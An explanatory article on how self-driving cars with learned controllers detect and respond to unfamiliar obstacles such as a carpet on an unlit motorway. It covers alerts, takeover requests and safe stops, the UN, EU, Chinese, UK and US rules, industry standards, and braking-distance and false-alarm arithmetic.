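# Autonomous vehicles and unfamiliar road obstacles: when a learned driving system should warn, stop or hand over control

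## The problem and the responses open to the car

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. In most current designs, at least part of that software is a learned controller, which means its steering, braking or planned path comes from a model trained on driving data instead of from hand-written rules. The data cover a great deal of ordinary traffic but cannot cover every obstacle a car might meet, such as cargo that has fallen off a lorry.

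Suppose a car with a learned driving system is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second, on an unlit motorway. A dark, half-unrolled carpet lies in its lane, and nothing like it appears in the training data. The software has a few seconds to brake, steer or do neither, and it may well have no internal label that fits a carpet. The carpet is an unfamiliar obstacle, meaning an object or road condition in the car's path that the training data did not cover or that the software cannot name. A flooded lane or a closed carriageway can also be one.

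### From sensor data to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out the usual order of modules in the traditional design. Sensor readings first go to a localisation layer, which combines them with a map. Perception software detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable area and estimates positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. A planner then chooses a path, and a control layer converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

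The system can lose the carpet at several points in this chain. The detector may return nothing, because dark fabric lying almost flat gives a camera little visual information at night. It may instead return a candidate with a low confidence score, which a later filter deletes. Engineers add such filters because a car that reacted to every low-confidence candidate would brake for steam and shadows.

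The classifier may also mislabel the carpet. A typical classifier computes a score z for each class on a fixed list and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). These add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera, so if the list has no entry for carpets or loose debris, all the probability goes to wrong classes. In his Karlsruhe doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) describes the assumption that the list is complete as a closed world. He adds that learned models tend to give high probabilities to their mistakes. The car will probably brake if it mistakes the carpet for a pedestrian, but it will drive straight on if it mistakes the carpet for a road marking.

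Correct perception does not guarantee a correct response. The perception system may correctly identify an object as solid and measure its size and position accurately, but the planner may still brake too late or swerve into an occupied lane.

Much of the difficulty lies in what the modules pass to one another. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that a detector typically passes on a bounding box and a class label but leaves out the context of the scene, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that errors build up from one stage to the next. A human driver might judge that a carpet in the road is soft from the way it sags, but a planner that receives only a box doesn't have that information. The modular design does let engineers trace a failure to a particular module and repair it there, which is an advantage after a crash.

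End-to-end software turns sensor data directly into a planned path, or even into driving commands. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a simple example, a network named CIL that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and outputs an action. It learns by imitation, with training adjusting the network until its outputs resemble what human drivers did in recorded drives. Other designs add side tasks such as object detection or depth estimation, whose outputs engineers can also inspect.

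A system that does not reduce the carpet to a box can in principle use the carpet's sag when planning a path, but nothing ensures that it will. If no driver in the recordings ever braked for a carpet, the system has no example to imitate, and its output depends on which familiar pattern the image resembles, such as a shadow or a patch of new tarmac. The system can miss the carpet in all the ways a modular chain can, but an engineer reading the logs has more trouble finding out which one occurred.

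The contrast is less sharp in practice. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. The systems surveyed keep plenty of internal structure, but they are all trained around the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a hybrid system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange both learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader) and explicit objects and road elements that other software can check.

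### Outside the training data

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data on which a model was trained. This is easy to confuse with driving outside the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare sign that belongs to the domain but appears in only a few training images may still be unfamiliar to the model. The carpet is like the rare sign, because an unlit motorway can be inside the domain and a check on road type, speed and weather would not detect a problem.

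Darkness alone can cause trouble for a vision model trained on daytime images. At night, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues use this as their example of covariate shift.

A related idea is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of relevant training data. Bogdoll contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the world itself, such as where a pedestrian will be several seconds from now. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about what the object in the lane is, or whether it is soft, is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether the next gust will move it is largely aleatoric. The distinction matters because high epistemic uncertainty is a natural trigger for a safety alert, a signal from the driving system to a driver,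 a remote assistant or another part of the software that it may be unable to handle the situation.

Such encounters matter mainly because, as Bogdoll observes, events that one person hardly ever meets become frequent for a fleet of cars all running the same software. Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Over that distance, something that happens once in a million miles would happen about 200 times.

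### Strange objects and strange scenes

A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may detect the carpet's shape even if no software can identify it, and a planner can avoid an unidentified shape.

Other cases provide no such cue. Tesla cars have encountered lorries carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. The detector correctly reports a traffic light on the back of the lorry, but the mistake is to treat it as one that controls traffic on the road.

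A car may also have room to continue when it should not. Cones across a motorway ramp mean that the ramp is closed, even if each cone is ordinary and there is a gap wide enough for a car. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lanes beside it may be clear but it is still sensible to turn round or take another route.

This limits what any measure of the model's own uncertainty can do. Elhafsi and colleagues argue that even a perception model with perfect uncertainty estimates could detect the stop sign on the billboard with full confidence, since nothing about the sign itself is unfamiliar. Better distance sensors don't help either. The car needs some way to work out what the arrangement of objects means in time to respond.

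### What the car can do

Slowing down is the least demanding response for the software, which only has to detect early that something may be wrong, without identifying the object or finding its exact outline. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the car can speed up again. Slowing down also leaves more time for every other response. It mainly assumes that the traffic behind will slow down too.

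To steer round the carpet, the software must locate its edges, find a free lane next to it, predict how vehicles in that lane will move, and have some reason to expect the carpet to stay put. Misidentifying the carpet may do no harm as long as the software has its shape and position right. A loose tarpaulin is harder to steer round because its shape and position keep changing in the wind.

Stopping in the lane requires enough distance to brake and attentive drivers behind. The risk is small on a quiet residential street, but on an unlit motorway the stationary car becomes an obstacle for following traffic. Pulling over reduces that danger if there is an empty hard shoulder within reach. However, the car has to find it with the same sensors and software that have just failed to interpret the road ahead. Either manoeuvre can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for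 the stable and usually stopped state it reaches when it cannot continue.

The car can also hand the problem to a person in the driving seat, but that person's role depends on the level of automation. The standard classification, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises continually, so the driver is responsible for spotting the carpet whether or not the car gives a warning. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 a human must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. At Levels 4 and 5 no human has to take over, and the ADS itself must perform the fallback, which means switching to a safer state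 when normal driving is no longer possible.

The Level 3 alert is a takeover request. *Level of Driving Automation*, a reproduction of SAE's table of roles, lists the duties of the person in the seat: to be receptive to the request, to respond in a timely manner and to determine whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. Under the standard's earlier edition, SAE International (2016), the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request. At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in five seconds, so a takeover request for the carpet is useful only if the software has flagged the carpet at night from well beyond that distance.

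The levels assign roles and do not predict behaviour. SAE International notes that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Legal duties are separate from both roles and behaviour.

A car with nobody in the driving seat can ask for remote assistance, in which a person gives advice while the car keeps control of its own steering and braking. This requires a data connection, an available assistant, camera images good enough to judge from and, most importantly, time. It suits a car already waiting in front of a row of cones, but is too slow for one that will reach a carpet in the road in three seconds.

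### Two opposite errors

Sometimes the car should carry on. A plastic bag in the lane or a picture of a stop sign is no reason to stop on a motorway. The software can therefore make two kinds of error. It can drive on with false confidence in a situation it cannot handle, which is a missed alarm, or it can stop or request help when it could have handled the situation, which is a false alarm.

False alarms can cause harm. Elhafsi and colleagues put billboards with stop signs, lorries carrying traffic lights and out-of-place objects such as boats and elephants into a driving simulator. They report that every one of these edge cases made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. They had written the car's planner themselves, with a simple rule to stop for any stop sign the detector found. The experiment therefore shows how a correct detection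 can lead to a dangerous stop, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial cars.

Moving the alert threshold to reduce one of the two errors increases the other. A lower threshold catches more real trouble but produces more false alarms, which add up quickly because the software checks so often. The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues tested ran twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour. If a monitor at that rate wrongly raised an alert in one check out of a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, the car would produce about seven false alarms an hour, enough to give a driver good reason to ignore later alerts. To reduce both errors, the alert has to be based on better information.

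### Where the judgement should come from

Researchers and companies disagree about who or what should supply that information. Some would rely on a human, because people are good at it and hardly anyone is confused by lights on a lorry. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, calls for safety-critical control systems to draw on pilots and operators who may override them in exceptional conditions. But this works only if the human is watching or the car detects the trouble and warns them. In a fatal crash in Jiangxi in October 2025, a car using driver assistance failed to detect a stalled semi-trailer and its driver was distracted, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

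Waymo is the most prominent advocate of a separate safety check. Such a check is one kind of runtime monitor, software that watches the controller or its inputs during driving and can raise an alert or trigger a fallback. Waymo describes an onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws and intervenes if the path breaks one of them or risks a collision. This layer can stop the car from acting on a controller's mistake. *Science of Safe AI* identifies a weakness in runtime monitoring in general, which is that the correct answer is not available while the car is moving. If neither the controller nor the monitor detects the carpet, a path through it passes the check.

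Others want the controller to estimate its own limits. One common method trains several networks on the same task and treats disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The controller then produces the warning itself and can slow the car before anything else intervenes. Bogdoll reports that methods of this family improve both accuracy and calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual correctness) on out-of-distribution inputs. He also notes that many of them are slow because they run the network more than once per input, and that the two kinds of uncertainty remain hard to tell apart. This approach can also fail on the billboard, because all the networks may detect a stop sign in it.

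Tesla relies on broader training. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down as rules, that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined, and that end-to-end networks scale easily to the "fat and long tail" of real-world events. The argument has some merit, because every hand-written rule about cones leaves out some arrangement of cones, and an obstacle is no longer unfamiliar once it enters the training data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo now trains its driving model end to end too, which lends the argument some support.

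Waymo replies that training of this kind is not enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in a high bar. Rapid progress in AI could still prove the company wrong. For now, though, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system by Bogdoll's classification, so the driver remains responsible for dealing with the carpet, however broad the system's training.

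## What regulations and standards require

What the law requires when a car meets an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a carpet in the road, depends on who is driving. At Level 2, the law relies on the driver to respond. From Level 3 upwards, the main rules require the manufacturer to show that the car can handle the obstacle, either alone or with the help of a person it has warned in time.

Most of the detailed rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that use its UN Regulations, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

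### Driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 171

UN Regulation No. 171, which has applied to Level 2 systems since September 2024, leaves the driver responsible throughout. The manufacturer's main duty is to keep the driver attentive. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds, then escalate its warnings and bring itself to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The driver's behaviour triggers this sequence, regardless of what is in the road. The system must also tell the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its design limits, but this requirement doesn't help if the system misses an obstacle, such as a carpet.

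### Takeover requests under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023. The driver must be available to respond to a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The regulation's examples include roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

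The system must escalate its takeover request within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may start no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. The car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of emergency braking.

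A car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in ten seconds, so the takeover procedure suits the end of a motorway much better than the carpet. For sudden obstacles, the regulation separately requires the system to keep driving until the person takes over, and to carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it. Under the regulation, the software must therefore deal with the carpet whether or not the driver helps.

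Compliance still depends on detecting the obstacle. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but a manufacturer could dispute whether hitting a dark, flat object at night is either. The regulation's track tests for a blocked lane use targets such as a stationary car, a motorcycle and a pedestrian. Driving datasets contain many of these, so a system can pass the tests without ever encountering an unfamiliar obstacle.

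### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). They are the first global framework for Levels 3, 4 and 5, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. GTR 26 is also for countries such as the United States and Canada, where it has no force until they write it into domestic law.

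As of October 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force either. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. But the United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notification only on 30 July, starting a six-month objection period that ends on 30 January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object in that time.

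The new rules contain few numbers. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

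The general requirement is that an ADS perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley quotes more specific duties from the draft GTR. The system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task, its driving must not cause a collision, and it must aim to make a collision less severe if it cannot avoid one. These duties apply to the carpet even if the rules do not name carpets.

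Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in applying the benchmark. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is to accompany both texts, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply it, but may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly or combine methods. In its guidance on traffic cutting in, UN Regulation No. 157 already gives an example of a reference driver that begins braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger.

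Such a model is harder to apply to the carpet because it does not specify when a person would have recognised the carpet as a danger. A manufacturer might argue that a careful human would have hit it too, and if the assessor agreed, the car could meet the benchmark despite the collision.

### Features with and without a fallback user

Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 divide automated driving features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to take over on request. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user, although there may be people in the car (SAE, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The draft GTR required a car with an ADSF-1 feature to check continuously that the fallback user was awake and correctly seated, according to the US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026).

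An ADSF-2 feature must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition (the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition) without help. The rules are less clear about an ADSF-1 feature that has no time for a handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a clarification in papers for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises their proposals. They would require an ADSF-1 feature to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remained for a safe handover, or if a handover had begun but the user was not suitably engaged when the time ran out. This is meant to avoid giving control to someone unprepared, which could happen if a carpet were only a few seconds ahead.

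The same group proposed rules for the warning and the handover. A takeover request would start with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and grow stronger if the user was slow to re-engage. It would always include vibration or another touch signal when the user had to act immediately. The car would switch off any films or games it had allowed during automated driving. It would give up control gradually and could take it back if the handover was becoming unsafe. These rules were all still proposals when the meeting opened.

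Neither text has a clear equivalent of the ten seconds in Regulation No. 157. Sidley says the draft GTR has no quantitative performance requirements, although a later amendment, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to an annex table. The manufacturer decides how much time a user needs and justifies the figure in its safety case. That makes sense for cars with very different sensors and speeds, but an outsider can't check compliance just by timing a handover.

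### Limits on learning after approval

Bennett Jones reports that, under the new framework, an ADS cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, so it could not learn from the carpet on the spot. A separate UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, describes engineers retraining the model away from the road instead. The new version then needs fresh validation and assessment before a controlled update.

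This prevents a car from learning a bad response from one unusual event, and it keeps an untested change from spreading through a fleet. It also delays fixes, so until the update arrives, every car in the fleet has the same weakness as the first one that encountered the carpet.

In another paper for the Sydney meeting, Japan acknowledged that end-to-end software can respond flexibly to traffic, but raised concerns that its failures are hard to trace and reproduce. It proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems, then discuss whether they call for special requirements, and only then amend the text.

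### What counts as a safe stop

FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from a European project on automated driving, requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash and doesn't specify how good the stop has to be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "minimal risk condition". The attainable condition is the best the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving software. The expected condition is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weak software.

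Suppose there is an empty hard shoulder beside the carpet, but the software cannot find it in the dark. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, while the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. If the rule refers to the attainable condition, a manufacturer could satisfy it by stopping in the lane only because its system was too poor to find the shoulder. The Stanford analysis finds that SAE's formal definition matches the attainable condition, although people often use the term to mean the expected one.

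A proposal on end states for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the new UN rules, expects the car to end up fully stopped, with its parking brake and perhaps its hazard lights on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE argues that, after leaving the operational design domain, both types of feature must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the experts drafting the guidance left out an explanation of how fallback might differ between the two types because they had not fully explored the question. The complete guidance document is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

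Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that the situation required. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to interpret this duty, notes that the text does not require a report when the car reaches the condition but stops somewhere unsafe, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. If a car stops in a motorway lane in the dark and following drivers only just avoid it, the incident may therefore go unreported under this duty. Other reporting duties can apply if a crash causes injury or a tow-away. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has left the question of collisions partly caused by the choice of stopping place for its next phase.

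An international standard for the manoeuvre, ISO (2024), sets minimum requirements for stopping in a traffic lane and on a road shoulder. It does not cover the detection methods that trigger the manoeuvre, and detection may be the hardest part when the obstacle is unfamiliar.

### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told UN colleagues in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detail. The standard's treatment of the automatic stop, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is an example.

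If a Level 3 fallback user fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and must be able to change lanes during it. It should try to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, and may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The hazard lights must come on and the user must be able to intervene. Afterwards, nobody can reactivate the system until the powertrain has been restarted. Similar rules apply to a Level 4 car, which may also stop in another safe area. On an unlit motorway, this limit on stopping in the lane is stricter than the proposed UN guidance, which lists such a stop as one possible outcome.

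In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 (European Commission, 2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, so its requirements cannot depend on anyone on board taking over. It lists debris and lost cargo among the obstacles that the system may have to detect and respond to, and is one of the few rules to mention something like the carpet. When the car can't continue, it must slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stop in the safest possible place. It may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause has gone.

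The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly assigns legal responsibility. Its safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The person in the seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. After a transition demand, this protection ends with the transition period. The car must still deal safely with a user's failure to respond, but the user again has a driver's legal responsibility. Much of the detail, including the technical requirements, depends on secondary legislation.

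### The United States

The United States has no federal safety standard specific to ADS. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act against unsafe vehicles, but no federal rule sets how soon a car must alert someone to the carpet or where it must stop. The agency's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026) requested comments on the draft GTR. According to the notice, a country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting a GTR, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators and companies accept as good evidence.

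NHTSA (2024) proposed AV STEP, a programme whose application process would cover fallback response, among other subjects. The agency is collecting comments from July 2026 until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and warnings to users. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules.

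State rules matter more in the meantime. California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated system was switched off or overridden during testing. The California DMV has now adopted a narrower measure, which companies preferred, covering only cases in which a test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects the driving task. This removes many trivial reports, but a company could also leave out the carpet case by classing the car's failure to react as a limit of its design and reserving "system failure" for something that has broken.

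### Standards for what nobody has foreseen

Voluntary standards deal with that difference more directly. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, such as when a working camera and detector miss the carpet.

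ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A stationary lorry in fog may be a known hazardous scenario, which engineers can design and test for. A carpet on the road is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thinks of it or a car encounters it. Developers then move it into the known group, change the system and test again. The standard requires them to reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

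Developers cannot write a test for a scenario they don't know about, so they have to estimate the remaining risk indirectly, for example by driving long distances, varying scenarios at random in simulation and counting how often something new turns up. If new hazards keep appearing at a steady rate, many probably remain unknown. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain, but only for the roads and conditions the developers have sampled.

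UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many hazards and weaknesses that the safety case should consider, but doesn't prescribe particular sensors or algorithms. It also requires the developer to keep checking the safety case's assumptions against what happens on the road. If the safety case assumes that the detector finds nearly all debris, failing to detect a carpet on the road counts as evidence against that assumption, even if nobody crashed.

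ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It extends safety work to the training data, including what the data should cover and how developers find gaps in them, and to monitoring after release. It addresses the learned controller more directly than the other standards do. It provides a process for finding and managing a model's weaknesses, but no universal score that a model must reach before it can drive at night.

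### The dispute over numbers and outcomes

The comments on the draft GTR show how hard it is to write rules for unforeseen situations. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Performance-based requirements set the result a car must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also favoured that approach and wanted the GTR ratified, but thought the draft too vague in some places and too prescriptive in others. It objected that nobody can currently measure a "competent and careful" driver, and quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards do not yet exist. It argued that an absolute ban on causing collisions does not account for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users or the physics of stopping, and asked for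 a test of unreasonable risk instead. It also opposed detailed rules for internal processes, such as documenting the qualifications of staff who work on simulation tools.

The Alliance's most relevant complaint is about the duty to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The draft does not define how many scenarios are enough, and the Alliance feared "an infinite test space". For example, fallen cargo in general is foreseeable, but the carpet, half unrolled on an unlit road, is one of countless variations.

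A fixed list of test objects would give manufacturers the certainty they want, but they would train their systems on those objects. An assessor could prevent this by keeping some of the objects secret and changing them regularly. The required result could still be a number, such as the speed at impact or the distance at which the car began to slow. Numerical limits also work well for requirements that do not depend on the object, such as the ten-second wait in Regulation No. 157. The safety case is more useful for explaining why the car should be expected to cope with the next unfamiliar object, which no fixed test can show.

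### Requirements that a test could check

The list below is an interpretation of what these rules and standards imply for a learned controller that meets an unfamiliar obstacle. No regulator has issued it, and some items go beyond what any binding text requires.

1. The car responds to anything solid in its path, whatever class the software gives it. Testers can check this on a track with objects that the developer has not seen.
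2. The controller estimates its own competence. Its estimate should drop in the situations where it does in fact drive badly, including those where familiar objects appear in a misleading arrangement.
3. The car begins to slow down before it is certain what it has detected. The measure is how much speed it has lost by the time a full stop or a swerve becomes necessary.
4. Any alert to a human comes early enough for that person to understand the situation and act. If there is too little time, the car must not depend on an answer.
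5. The car reaches a safe state if no human answers. Tests should include a sleeping fallback user and a lost data connection, and should judge the place where the car stops as well as whether it stops.
6. False alarms stay below a stated rate over long stretches of ordinary driving, with shadows, steam and plastic bags included. Without such a limit, a car could satisfy most of this list by braking for everything.
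7. The car records what its sensors detected, what the controller estimated, when it raised an alert and what happened next. The record should also cover encounters that ended without a crash, so that engineers can find the carpet in the data before another car reaches one.

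## What can be calculated and proved

Engineers can use a car's braking distance to calculate how early it must detect an obstacle, such as a carpet on the road. With probability theory, they can calculate how many false alarms to expect from a given error rate and, under certain assumptions, put an upper bound on the share of dangerous cases that pass without an alert. Nobody can calculate what a learned controller will do when it encounters the carpet.

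### Time and distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 120 km/h, hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 79 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the limit that several regulations set for an automatic stop, takes 139 metres. Each second of delay adds 33 metres, and a ten-second warning to the driver uses up 333 metres if the car keeps its speed. The delay includes the software's calculations, the build-up of brake pressure and, after a handover, the driver's reaction time.

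The table shows how much delay the car can afford if it detects the carpet from 80, 150 or 350 metres away.

| Detection range | Spare time before braking at 7 m/s² | Spare time before braking at 4 m/s² | Ten-second warning at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.02 s | None, already too late | Impossible |
| 150 m | 2.1 s | 0.3 s | Impossible |
| 350 m | 8.1 s | 6.3 s | Possible, but leaves 17 m |

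At 80 metres, the car can stop in time only on a dry road and with almost no delay. If the brakes act after half a second, it reaches the carpet at 54 km/h, and after a full second at 77 km/h. A swerve may still work if there is a free lane and enough grip. Moving sideways by 3 metres at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about two seconds, or 67 metres of road. Swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at motorway speed a swerve can need less road than a stop.

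If an obstacle is detected 150 metres away, the software has time to check the sensor data again before braking hard, but the system still can't rely on a driver to take over.

At 350 metres the driver could help, but not if the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, because the driver would then take control only half a second before reaching the carpet. If the car instead starts slowing gently, at 1.6 m/s², when it issues the request, it will be down to 63 km/h after ten seconds, with 96 metres left. This gives the driver more time, and continued braking at the same rate will stop the car just short of the carpet even if the driver does nothing.

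The same formula gives a safe speed for a known detection range. A car that detects dark, flat objects only within 80 metres, and takes one second to react, can stop in time from 98 km/h with hard braking or from 78 km/h at 4 m/s². To use this limit, the developer needs to know the car's true detection range at night.

### When an alert is worth its cost

Early detections are usually uncertain, so the software needs a rule for how likely a danger must be to justify an alert. Suppose an alert causes a loss c whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If the danger is real with probability p, doing nothing causes an average loss of p·L. The alert is justified when p·L > c, or p > c/L.

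In an invented example, a needless slowdown counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision with the carpet as 500. The car should then slow down once the probability of failure exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%. An emergency stop on an unlit motorway might count as 50 units because another car could hit the stopped car from behind, so stopping is better than doing nothing only when the probability of failure exceeds 10%. The car should therefore slow down at a much lower probability of failure than would justify an emergency stop.

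The rule assumes that the alert prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction r, the threshold rises to c/(r·L). For a takeover request, r depends on the distance to the obstacle. A request at 350 metres might prevent half the expected loss, which would double the threshold to 0.4%. At 80 metres r is close to zero, so the car should brake rather than wait for the driver.

The rule also assumes that p is accurate. If an overconfident classifier puts the risk at one in 5,000 when it is really one in two, the rule gives no alert.

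Finally, the rule treats each alert as a separate decision with a fixed penalty. In practice, each false alarm reduces the driver's trust in later alerts. The car can also wait a tenth of a second and take another sensor reading, which provides new information, but the car travels another 3 metres in that time.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

At the error rate used earlier, one false alarm in 1,000 checks, a monitor that checks safe road ten times a second gives 36 false alarms an hour. If the car meets a real unfamiliar obstacle once in 1,000 hours, even a monitor that never misses one would give about 36,000 false alarms for each correct alert. A monitor can therefore be right in 99.9% of its checks and still be useless for alerting drivers. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require an error rate of one in 3.6 million checks.

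An easy remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive checks were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. At ten checks a second, that would happen about once in 28,000 hours. The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, by which time the car has travelled almost 7 metres. The car can spare that distance if it first detects the obstacle at 150 metres, but not at 80.

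Requiring three alarms in a row also makes the system more likely to miss the carpet. If the checks are again independent, a detector that finds the carpet in 90% of checks has only a 73% chance of finding it in all of the first three.

False alarms in successive checks are rarely independent, because successive camera frames show nearly the same scene. A shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Suppose a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The 36 false alarms an hour then arrive in about seven bursts, four or five of which last for at least three checks. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would therefore still produce more than four false alerts an hour, compared with one in 28,000 hours if the alarms were independent.

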